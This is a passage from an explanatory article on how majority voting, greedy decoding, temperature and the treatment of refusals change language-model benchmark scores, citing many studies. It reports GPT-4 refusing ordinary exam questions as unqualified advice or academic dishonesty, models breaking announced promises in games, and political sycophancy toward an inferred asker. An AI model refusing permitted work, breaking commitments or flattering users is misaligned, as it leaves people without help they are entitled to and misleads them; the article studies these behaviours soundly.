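On MATH, BARS was almost nine points more accurate than the full vote, but it answered only half the problems. When Liu and colleagues turned off its ability to decline, it scored 73.8%, the same as the vote, so the gain came entirely from leaving problems out. The vote solved 65% of the declined MATH problems, which their abstract describes as ones the model can't solve. With so few problems, the confidence intervals for BARS and the full vote overlap on both benchmarks, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

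Declining may still be the right choice in a system that can pass hard problems to a person. On the declined MATH problems, the vote was wrong 35% of the time, so declining them is worthwhile if leaving a problem unanswered is less than about a third as bad as answering it wrong. Someone who needs an answer to every problem would do better with the vote.

The treatment of disagreement can also determine whether a model passes an exam. In *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 each of 340 five-option questions seven times, in separate sessions, and took the most frequent answer. The score was 66.2%, above the 60% pass mark. All seven answers matched on half the questions, and 86.5% of those answers were right. On the other half, the most frequent answer was right only 46% of the time. An evaluator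 who required all seven answers to match could therefore report 86.5% by excluding the other questions, or a failing 43.2% by counting them as wrong.

Agreement was clearly informative in that exam, unlike in Bahuguna's tests of small models on GPQA. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but none was above 0.6. Accepting only answers with high agreement would still have included many wrong ones.

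### Discarding refusals and asking again

Sometimes a model doesn't choose an option. In the Korean exam, GPT-4 occasionally refused to answer on the grounds that it was not qualified to give medical advice, or that answering exam questions would be academically dishonest. Jang and colleagues discarded these refusals and resubmitted the question in a new session. If GPT-4 replied that several options were correct, or none, they counted the reply as wrong.

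These choices can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of draws, refuses in 20% and says in the other 20% that no option is correct. Its single-draw accuracy would be 75% under Jang and colleagues' treatment, 60% if refusals were also counted as wrong, and 100% if both kinds of reply were resubmitted.

Resubmission can change the winning option if the model refuses more often when it would otherwise have chosen certain options, because those options lose a larger share of their votes. If the model is equally likely to refuse whichever option it would have chosen, every option loses the same share and the ranking stays the same.

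For example, suppose a model's reasoning leads to A, a risky drug, 60% of the time and to B, a safer one, 40% of the time. If it refuses half the time when its reasoning leads to A and never when it leads to B, its replies will be 30% A, 40% B and 30% refusals. After the evaluator resubmits the refusals, B gets 57% of the answers and will usually win. From the recorded answers alone, this model looks the same as one that simply prefers B. In both cases, the score covers only the replies in which the model answers, while a person who asks once has a 30% chance of getting no answer.

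Resubmission at least keeps every question in the test, as long as the model eventually answers. Dropping refused questions changes which questions the score covers, and the dropped ones may have something in common. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found a strong pattern of this kind in bias tests that used written responses instead of multiple choice. In one set about people with mental health conditions, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Evaluators who discard refusals before scoring would miss this difference.

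Even the method of detecting refusals can change the results. Kashif and colleagues' original filter searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals written with a curly one in response to a second set of prompts. With that filter, Llama appeared 1.15 times as likely to refuse prompts about North Koreans as prompts about Americans. After they corrected it, the ratio was 1.76.

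*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, reports worst-case bounds alongside the score for answered items when answers are missing. For accuracy, the lower bound counts every missing answer as wrong and the upper bound counts every one as right. One model declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none. When a quarter of the answers are missing, the accuracy bounds are 25 points apart, however accurate the remaining answers are.

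Another check is to fill in missing answers and see whether the conclusions change. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in which models choose between A and B, normally excludes refusals. Its alternative analysis replaces each refusal with the most common response to the same item. This can't change which option leads, but it makes the model look more consistent. Suppose ten draws produce six As, two Bs and two refusals. Excluding the refusals gives A 75% of the votes, and replacing them with As gives it 80%. Counting them as draws without votes gives A 60%, which would miss a 70% threshold.

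## Does a consensus give the same answer as greedy decoding?

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, gives the same answer as a vote over many draws when the model replies with a single token. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the two can disagree, and the winning answer in the vote can change with the temperature.

### Answers of a single token

If the first token is the answer, greedy decoding picks the most probable option, which is the modal answer. A vote estimates the modal answer from repeated draws, so it takes more computation and sometimes picks a different option. In the temperature table near the start, the leading option had a probability of 63.7% at temperature 1.0. Greedy decoding would always pick it, whereas a plurality vote over three draws, with ties broken at random, would pick it 74.5% of the time.

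At temperature 0.5, the leading option has a probability of 86.9%, and the same vote would select it 96.0% of the time. Temperature changes how quickly the vote settles but not the ranking of the options, so with unlimited draws the vote always settles on the same option. Evaluators who run a model on their own hardware can usually skip the draws and read the probability of each answer letter directly.

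### When the model reasons first

Suppose a model can start its reasoning on a question with one of three tokens, and that token fully determines the rest of the text. The first token has a probability of 40% and leads to answer B. The second (35%) and the third (25%) both lead to answer A.

Greedy decoding takes the first token and answers B. Under sampling, the model answers A 60% of the time, so a vote over unlimited draws records A. Greedy decoding compares the three tokens separately, whereas a vote adds together the probabilities of all the reasoning that ends in the same answer. (The same thing can happen without any reasoning if the model has two ways of writing an option, such as "A" and "(A)", that start with different tokens.)

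The vote's answer also depends on the temperature. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains, a temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 0.25 the power is four, so the first token's share becomes

0.40⁴ / (0.40⁴ + 0.35⁴ + 0.25⁴) = 0.0256 / 0.0445 = 57.5%

| Temperature | First token (B) | Second token (A) | Third token (A) | Total for A | Unlimited vote |
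|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 60.0% | A |
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 35.4% | 21.9% | 57.2% | A |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% | 53.6% | A |
| 0.25 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% | 42.5% | B |
| 0.1 | 78.6% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 21.4% | B |

As the temperature drops, the three tokens keep their order, but the combined share of the second and third falls below half at about 0.38, and the consensus answer changes. A model can therefore have one modal answer at temperature 0.7 and another at 0.25, so a consensus answer means little unless the evaluator states the temperature. At temperatures close to zero, a vote gives the same answer as greedy decoding but takes more compute.

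Other sampling settings can have the same effect. Many systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.7, the model would keep only the first two tokens in the example, and B would win the vote with 53.3%. The more common values of 0.9 and 0.95 would keep all three.

Real reasoning involves a choice like this at every token, so any particular text is extremely improbable. If the most probable token had a 90% chance at each of 200 steps, sampling would reproduce the greedy text less than once in a billion draws. So the greedy answer is typical of the model only if most sampled texts reach the same answer.

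Greedy decoding may not find the most probable text either. Aboulalaâ points out that choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't maximize the probability of the whole sequence. If the first token in the example could continue in two equally likely ways, each full text would have a probability of 20%, less than the 35% for the text that starts with the second token.

Searching harder for the most probable text can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency, tested *beam search*, which keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable complete one. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Google's 20-billion-parameter UL2 model scored 23.6% with greedy decoding. Beam search scored 19.3% when it kept five texts and 16.1% when it kept ten. A vote over ten sampled answers scored 25.3%.

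### Early comparisons on reasoning tasks

In their main comparison of greedy decoding with a 40-answer vote, in 2022, Wang and colleagues also used multiple-choice tests. Besides AQuA, these included CommonsenseQA and the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Each vote score is an average over ten repetitions. The first figure in each pair is for greedy decoding and the second for the vote:

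| Model | AQuA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 23.6% → 26.9% | 51.4% → 55.7% | 42.9% → 49.5% |
| LaMDA | 17.7% → 26.8% | 57.9% → 63.1% | 55.1% → 59.8% |
| PaLM | 35.8% → 48.3% | 79.0% → 80.7% | 85.2% → 88.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 18.9% → 25.6% | 46.6% → 54.9% | 43.1% → 53.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 39.8% → 52.0% | 79.0% → 81.5% | 83.6% → 87.5% |

The vote scored higher in all 15 cases, by between 1.7 and 12.5 points. These models are very old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of what current models would show.

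One of their examples has the same structure as the three-token case. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy answer left out the second stop and gave 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled answer subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, then subtracted 20 and also got 25. In a vote, both samples count towards 25.

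A single sampled answer is often less accurate than the greedy one, so a vote has to make up that difference before it can improve on greedy decoding. For UL2 on AQuA, one sampled answer scored 19.7% on average, about four points below greedy decoding, while a vote over five answers scored 24.9%, slightly above it. An evaluator who compares a vote with single sampled answers will therefore often report a larger gain than one who compares it with greedy decoding.

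Taking a consensus sometimes makes little difference to accuracy. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) tested a model on logical proofs about invented categories. It compared greedy decoding with a method that sampled 40 proofs, grouped those with the same logical content and chose the group with the highest total probability. Wang and colleagues had found that this kind of weighting scores about the same as a plain vote. On 100 examples, accuracy was 56% with the 40 samples and 54.5% with greedy decoding, not a significant difference. Where the model was wrong, it tended to give the incorrect proof more total probability than the correct one, in which case adding up probability across samples can't correct the error.

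### Greedy decoding against the average draw

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, made a different comparison that readers could easily mistake for this one. They compared greedy decoding with the average accuracy of single draws, without any vote. On the 3,000 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Redux, they took 32 draws per question at temperature 1.0, with written reasoning:

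| Model | Greedy decoding | Average single draw |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-34B | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4% | 61.7% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8% | 50.7% |

Greedy decoding did better than the average draw for six of the seven models. This doesn't show that it would beat a vote, since a vote usually beats the average draw too. If the greedy answer were always the modal answer, greedy decoding would match the accuracy of a vote over unlimited draws, and both would beat the average draw on most benchmarks.

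The exception, Llama-3-8B, ranked last under greedy decoding but ahead of Yi-1.5-6B and Mistral-7B on single draws. Its single draws scored 2.9 points above its greedy answers, about four times the standard deviation between its runs (0.7 points). It led Yi-1.5-6B by only 1.1 points on single draws.

Song and colleagues also give an extreme example of a greedy answer that differs from most of the model's sampled answers. A boy's parents pay $60 for ten karate classes and won't pay again if the cost per class he attends is more than $10. The problem is to find how many classes he can miss, which is four, since he has to attend six. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was right, but 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong.

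The greedy answer was right by accident, though Song and colleagues take the example as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning. The model divided $60 by ten to get a price of $6 per class, then subtracted six from the ten classes to get four. A vote might still have found the right answer, even though only 11% of the draws gave it, because the four wrong answers printed in the paper are all different (10, 1, 16 and 9). The example doesn't show which answer was the most common.

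### Sampling switched off in newer models

A more recent comparison covers models that write long reasoning by default. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked three models to judge whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarized. They used about 5,200 items from SummaC, a benchmark with human verdicts, and ran each model three times at temperature 0.6 and once with sampling switched off. The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

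| Model | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority scored 1.4 to 3.0 points higher than greedy decoding. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance. It clearly does compared with the majority, but the loss compared with a single sampled run is at most 0.7 points and never more than one standard deviation of the single runs, so it could be chance.

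The majority vote's higher score doesn't prove that greedy decoding missed the models' most frequent answers. With two possible verdicts, a vote over three draws can score higher than a vote over unlimited draws, as happened on the benchmark whose score first rose and then fell. We would need more runs per item to tell the two explanations apart.

Haldar and Hockenmaier describe temperature 0.6 as the recommended default for all three models, so greedy decoding tests them outside their recommended settings. A known weakness of greedy decoding is repetition. Aboulalaâ explains that writing a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it, and without any randomness the text can get stuck in a loop. A model that gets stuck while reasoning may reach the length limit without answering, and the evaluator would probably count that as an error.

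### How Gemini Ultra reached 90% on MMLU

Google's *Gemini*, a technical report from December 2023, combines voting and greedy decoding in one rule. For each MMLU question, the model samples 32 answers with reasoning. If the agreement among them is above a threshold, the rule records the majority answer. Otherwise, it records the model's greedy answer without reasoning. Google calls this *uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought*.

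The report gives results for Google's largest model at the time, Gemini Ultra, and for OpenAI's GPT-4:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Vote over 32 answers | 85.0% | 87.3% | −2.3 |
| Routed between vote and greedy | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |

The routed rule uses the vote on high-agreement questions and the greedy answer on the rest. It scores 90.0%, although greedy decoding alone scores 84.0% and the plain vote 85%, because each method does better on the questions where the rule uses it. The rule differs from greedy decoding only on the high-agreement questions, so using the vote there must add six points to overall accuracy. Similarly, it differs from the plain vote only on the remaining questions, so using the greedy answer there must add five points.

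These differences are measured over the whole benchmark, so the differences within each group are larger. For example, if a fifth of the questions fell below the threshold, the greedy answer would be 25 points more accurate than the vote on that fifth, and the vote would be 7.5 points more accurate on the rest. Google's appendix doesn't give the actual split. The calculation assumes that the greedy answers behind the 84.0% are the same ones that the rule falls back on.

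Greedy decoding and the vote had almost the same accuracy but were right on very different questions. Unlike the vote, the fallback uses neither sampling nor written reasoning. Google's explanation is that sampled reasoning might do worse than a greedy answer when the model is clearly inconsistent. It isn't clear from the scores whether the five points came from removing the randomness, the reasoning or both.

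A similar rule based on agreement did not improve accuracy on GPQA. But when agreement was low, that rule only took a larger vote, whereas Google's switches to a different method of answering. Google's rule did not help GPT-4 either, which scored 87.3% both with it and with the plain vote. Perhaps nearly all of GPT-4's questions met the agreement threshold, or the two methods were about equally accurate on the rest.

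Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions. A very low threshold turns the rule into a plain vote, and a very high one turns it into greedy decoding, so the best threshold scores at least as well as either method on the questions used for tuning. This doesn't inflate the test score, because the test questions are different. But tuning needs questions with known answers that resemble the test, and someone using the model for other purposes may not have any.

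The comparison with GPT-4 is open to dispute because Gemini Ultra leads under only one of the four methods, the routing method that Google introduced in the same report. In Google's favour, it applied this method to both models, tuned the threshold for each, and listed GPT-4's resulting score in its main results table. However, the text compares Gemini's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which is GPT-4's published score with five solved examples in the prompt, so both the model and the method differ. When both models used the same method, Gemini led by 2.7 points with routing, and GPT-4 led by the same amount with five examples.

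Google also describes Gemini Ultra as the first model to exceed the 89.8% that MMLU's creators estimated for human experts. Only the routed score exceeds that estimate. With greedy decoding and one answer per question, the model got 84% right.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same question, mainly because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Graphics processors split sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can change with the type and number of processors and with the *batch size*, the number of requests processed together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model selects, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from different text.

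Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. They also compared BF16, a common 16-bit number format, with the more precise 32-bit format FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

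| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models, which write long reasoning, varied more than the other two. The 9.15 corresponds to fewer than three answers, because the test has only 30 problems. On MATH500, the same model's texts differed between setups for more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and for only 2.2% in FP32. Yet its MATH500 accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16, so most of the different texts must have led to the same result, or the changes cancelled out.

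On one setup, the model's top two candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding had removed a gap of almost six points, which is larger than the gap between the first two tokens in the three-token example.

Such large shifts are rare. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU questions 50 times each, varying the other requests processed alongside them, and recorded the ten most probable tokens at every step. For about 90% of these tokens, the probability changed by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and for roughly 1% it changed by as much as 5%. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied substantially, while those near 0 and 1 varied very little. The pattern was similar for all the models and processors they tried.

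The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this pattern. With two possible tokens, a rounding error that raises one token's score by a small amount d raises its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. For d = 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while one of 99% becomes 99.1%. Rounding can therefore change a one-letter answer only when the top two options are nearly tied, and a vote is also unreliable on those questions. Long reasoning is more vulnerable because it contains more tokens. If each token had a 0.2% chance of changing, a 1,000-token text would stay the same 13.5% of the time.

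Greedy decoding can be made repeatable by using FP32, but this takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues built a version that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing texts below 3.4%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes another solution from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which rewrote the calculations so that other requests in a batch no longer affect the result.

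Joshi and colleagues oppose making this the standard, because a single fixed output hides how a model's answers are distributed. In the three-token example, a perfectly repeatable system would answer B every time, so an evaluator who ran it a hundred times would see complete agreement, even though the model gives A in 60% of draws at temperature 1.0. Repeatability is still useful for finding software faults or checking someone else's result. For measuring accuracy, Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 if the evaluator can do only one greedy run.

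A vote over repeated greedy runs is a poor substitute for a vote over sampled answers. Greedy runs differ only through rounding, so they mostly produce texts that branch off from the same greedy path. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) compared self-consistency over answers sampled at temperature 0.8 with self-consistency over greedy answers. A verification step accepted 64.9% of the outputs as correct with sampling and 56.2% with greedy decoding.

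An evaluator can make greedy answers more varied by changing the prompt. Wang and colleagues arranged the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt in 40 different orders and took a vote over the 40 greedy answers. On ARC-Challenge this vote scored 57.0%, compared with 55.1% for one greedy answer and 59.8% for a vote over 40 sampled answers. On grade-school mathematics the same three methods scored 19.2%, 17.1% and 27.7%.

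## What does recording only the majority answer hide about a model's behaviour?

Many multiple-choice questions for language models have no answer key. For example, researchers ask which policy a model prefers, how a particular citizen would vote, or whether the model would keep a promise in a game. For these questions, the finding may be how often the model gives each answer. A model that picks an option 55% of the time behaves differently from one that picks it every time, but a majority vote over enough draws records the same answer for both.

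### How a vote changes the shares

Suppose a model picks A in 55% of draws and B in 45%. By the majority-voting formula, five draws produce a majority for A 59.3% of the time, so the split becomes roughly 59/41. With 1,001 draws it is 99.9 to 0.1. The table shows how often a vote records the less common of two options:

| True share of the less common option | 3 draws | 5 draws | 21 draws | 101 draws |
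|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 32.1% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An evaluator who asks one question and records only the majority answer sees "A" or "B", not these percentages. The distorted shares appear when they average over many questions, or many simulated people, with similar splits.

These distortions can cancel out in an overall average and still make comparisons between groups inaccurate. Suppose simulated voters in one group have a 60% chance of voting Democratic on each draw, and those in another group of equal size have a 40% chance. If only the majority answer from five draws is recorded for each voter, the expected Democratic shares become 68.3% and 31.7%. The overall share is still 50%, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 36.5.

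Recording only the majority answer can also hide how much a model's behaviour changes between versions. When there are two options, a fall in one option's share from 45% to 10% leaves the majority over many draws unchanged, while a fall from 51% to 49% reverses it.

### Rare answers

If a model picks a harmful option in 10% of draws, a majority vote over five draws records that option only 0.9% of the time. This is misleading if each user receives a single draw, because the recorded rate suggests that about nine in 1,000 users would get the harmful answer, when about 100 would. Someone who asks five times would have a 41% chance of getting it at least once.

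The 0.9% is the right figure if the deployed system also takes five draws under the same settings and shows the user only the majority answer. The single-draw rate would then overstate the risk.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from four small models, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers. The most common label is "refusal", although half the responses gave at least limited help. Merging the partial and full answers into one category would produce a tie.

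Larsen treats the majority label over all 20 responses as the ground truth. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched it 92.5% of the time, and a majority of three matched it 95.1%. This is a reasonable way to measure how quickly an evaluator finds the model's usual behaviour. But when used to measure safety, it counts a compliant response as a sampling error if the model usually refuses the request, even though a user could receive that response. Larsen examines this risk separately. Across the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two.

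Observing much rarer answers takes far more draws. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 draws at temperature 1.0, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

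Those larger figures err in the opposite direction because, like pass@k, they count a request the same way whether one response was harmful or 5,000 were. They are also sensitive to mistakes by the model that judges the responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response on 63% of requests whose responses were all harmless. Angell and colleagues also estimate the probability of a harmful response to each request, which is more informative than either extreme.

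### Broken promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models keep their promises in simple games. In one game, each player takes between zero and five fish from a shared lake, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three fish per player. The prompt tells the model what it has publicly announced and what the other players have announced. The model then chooses its real action in private. (Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so every model faced the same situations.)

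They took five draws per situation at temperature 1.0 and recorded the most common action. Averaged across the models, this action broke the promise in 56.6% of situations. An appendix reports how well the draws agreed, shown here for six of the models beside their rates of promise-breaking:

| Model | Average agreement | All five draws the same | No majority | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
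| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 61.4% | 4.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 48.1% | 5.3% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 78.3% | 45.4% | 16.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.1% | 22.2% | 21.6% | 29.4% |

The vote discards the draws that don't match the recorded action, which make up 2% of draws for Claude and 31% for Qwen3-30B. If every situation counts equally, the rate of broken promises in the recorded actions can therefore differ from the rate over all draws by at most 2 percentage points for Claude and 31 for Qwen3-30B. The limit for Qwen3-30B is larger than its entire recorded rate.

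The agreement figures don't show the size of the error, or even its direction. Suppose the model announces that it will take two fish, and its five draws are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The recorded action is 2, so the promise counts as kept, although three of the five draws broke it. A plurality vote can miss frequent promise-breaking in this way because only one number keeps the promise, while the draws that break it can be scattered across five others. If all five draws differ from the announcement, the promise counts as broken however much they disagree with each other.

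Ties add another distortion because Shi and colleagues resolve them by choosing the smallest number. This favours restraint in the fishing game but selfishness in a game where players contribute tokens to a shared pool. The tie rule can hardly affect Claude's results, but it could matter for Qwen3-30B, which had no majority in more than a fifth of situations.

Even five identical draws can hide a less common answer. A model that picks one option with 90% probability and another with 10% gives the same answer in all five draws 59% of the time.

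### Simulated voters

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used two models to predict how respondents to a large election survey voted in three US presidential elections. Each prompt described one respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and the model chose between the two main candidates. Qi and colleagues ran each prompt five times at temperature 0.7 and recorded the majority answer, because each voter casts only one ballot.

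They also compared recording only the majority answer with keeping each answer's share of the runs, so that a voter with three Democratic runs out of five counts as 60% of a Democratic vote. In their theoretical example, every voter in a group has that 60% share, and 60% of the group really voted Democratic. Averaging the shares gives the correct result, while majority voting gives the Democrats 100%, an error of 40 points.

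Choosing between majority voting and averaging the runs made little difference in the experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all five runs agreed for 99.3% to 99.6% of voters, and the two methods never differed by more than 1.5 points for any group. With Llama-3.1-8B, all five runs agreed for only 84% to 90% of voters, but the choice of method still changed the largest group error by at most 1.4 points, and neither method consistently gave the smaller error. Qi and colleagues prove that averaging the runs never gives a larger error for a group than the single runs give on average. Majority voting has no such guarantee, and its error was larger than the single-run average for 16 of 46 groups.

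Neither method fixed the models' systematic errors. Claude put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 points too low in every election, and it made the gap between men and women about three times too large. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, Claude chose the same candidate in all 20 repetitions for each gender, so recording the shares instead of the majority answer would not have helped.

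An accurate record of a model's answer distribution can still misrepresent public opinion, and measuring accuracy on individuals may not reveal the problem. As *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) points out, always predicting a group's most common answer gives the highest possible expected accuracy. In a group that splits 60/40, this is right for 60% of people, whereas predicting answers at random in the same proportions is right for only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A researcher who chose a method by accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that never predicts the minority answer.

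Asking a model directly what percentage of people would choose each answer can work better than simulating one respondent at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared the two methods on political survey questions. The simulated respondents consistently agreed with each other too much, while the direct estimates came fairly close to the real spread of opinion.

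### A finding that survived with one answer per question

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. Some prompts began with a sentence in which the asker identified as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican, and others had no introduction. They then measured how far the models' answers were from those of real Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1.

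Their main run used one draw per question at temperature 1.0, with no vote. To check whether chance had affected the results, they added three more draws per question and a run with greedy decoding. The table gives the average change in distance from Democrats' answers. The asymmetry is the difference between the two changes, with each figure rounded separately:

| | One draw | Average of four draws | Greedy decoding |
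|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative introduction | +0.148 | +0.150 | +0.148 |
| Progressive introduction | −0.010 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Asymmetry | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.161 |

All six models moved much further for a conservative than for a progressive in all three versions. Recording one answer per question didn't change the main finding.

One reason is that the models usually gave the same answer in all four draws. Another is that single draws, unlike majority votes, don't distort average shares. If a model splits 55/45 between A and B on many questions, one draw per question will give about 55% A and 45% B, with less noise as the number of questions grows. The asymmetry also held under greedy decoding, which is a harder test because it drops the less common answers, as a vote over many draws does.

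The slight shift towards Democrats' answers under the progressive introduction was less robust and disappeared in the four-draw average. Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the models moved 8.0 times as far to the right as to the left. Because the shift to the left was only 0.010, a few more draws could change that ratio greatly.

### When one answer is enough

A majority answer is useful when someone needs one stable answer, such as a label for a document or a ballot for a simulated voter. If a model chooses A 90% of the time, two single draws disagree 18% of the time, but two majority answers, each from five draws, disagree only 1.7% of the time.

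Majority voting removes very little of the randomness in a model's answers when the model has no clear preference. If it gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, two single draws disagree 49.5% of the time, and the majority answers from two sets of five draws disagree 48.3% of the time. The recorded answer is still close to a coin toss, but without the vote counts a reader can't distinguish it from a firm preference.

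When the options form a scale, an average can be more informative and more stable than a majority. Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026), in *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, had models rate restaurant reviews ten times each on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Averaging the ratings left about half as much random variation as taking a majority or rounding to the nearest step. All four London restaurants in the study had overall averages closest to "positive", so a single label for each would have made them look identical. The averages ranked them, but the differences were too small to establish which was best.

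*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested models that grade other models' answers. In 92 of 120 comparisons, averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most probable grade.

An evaluator who has already sampled the answers can keep the vote counts with almost no extra effort, and can always work out the majority answer from them later. But a few samples give only a rough estimate of each answer's share on any one question, and a rule that stops sampling early inflates the winner's share. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer 45% of the time will still give only harmless answers in about 5% of five-sample runs.

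## How should a consensus score be reported and compared?

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports three scores for the model o1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. The model averaged 74% with a single answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. All three scores are accurate, but a reader who sees only one needs to know how many answers were sampled per problem and how the final answer was chosen.

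AIME answers are whole numbers, not lettered options, but the reporting problem is the same as for multiple-choice tests.

### Consensus scores for o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Developers often label these scores "pass@1" and "cons@64". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on a reasoning model, defines both. For AIME, pass@1 is the average accuracy of 64 answers per problem at temperature 0.6, so it estimates single-draw accuracy. Cons@64 is the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers.

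The table shows both scores on the 2024 AIME. The last three models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's output:

| Model | Single answer | Vote over 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | 16.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 10.3 |
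| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores 14 points lower than the 14-billion one on single answers but three points higher under the vote. The exam has only 30 problems, so that three-point lead is a single problem and means little. It is more interesting that the 14-point gap disappears. Under the vote, the 70-billion-parameter model also ties R1, which scores almost ten points higher on single answers.

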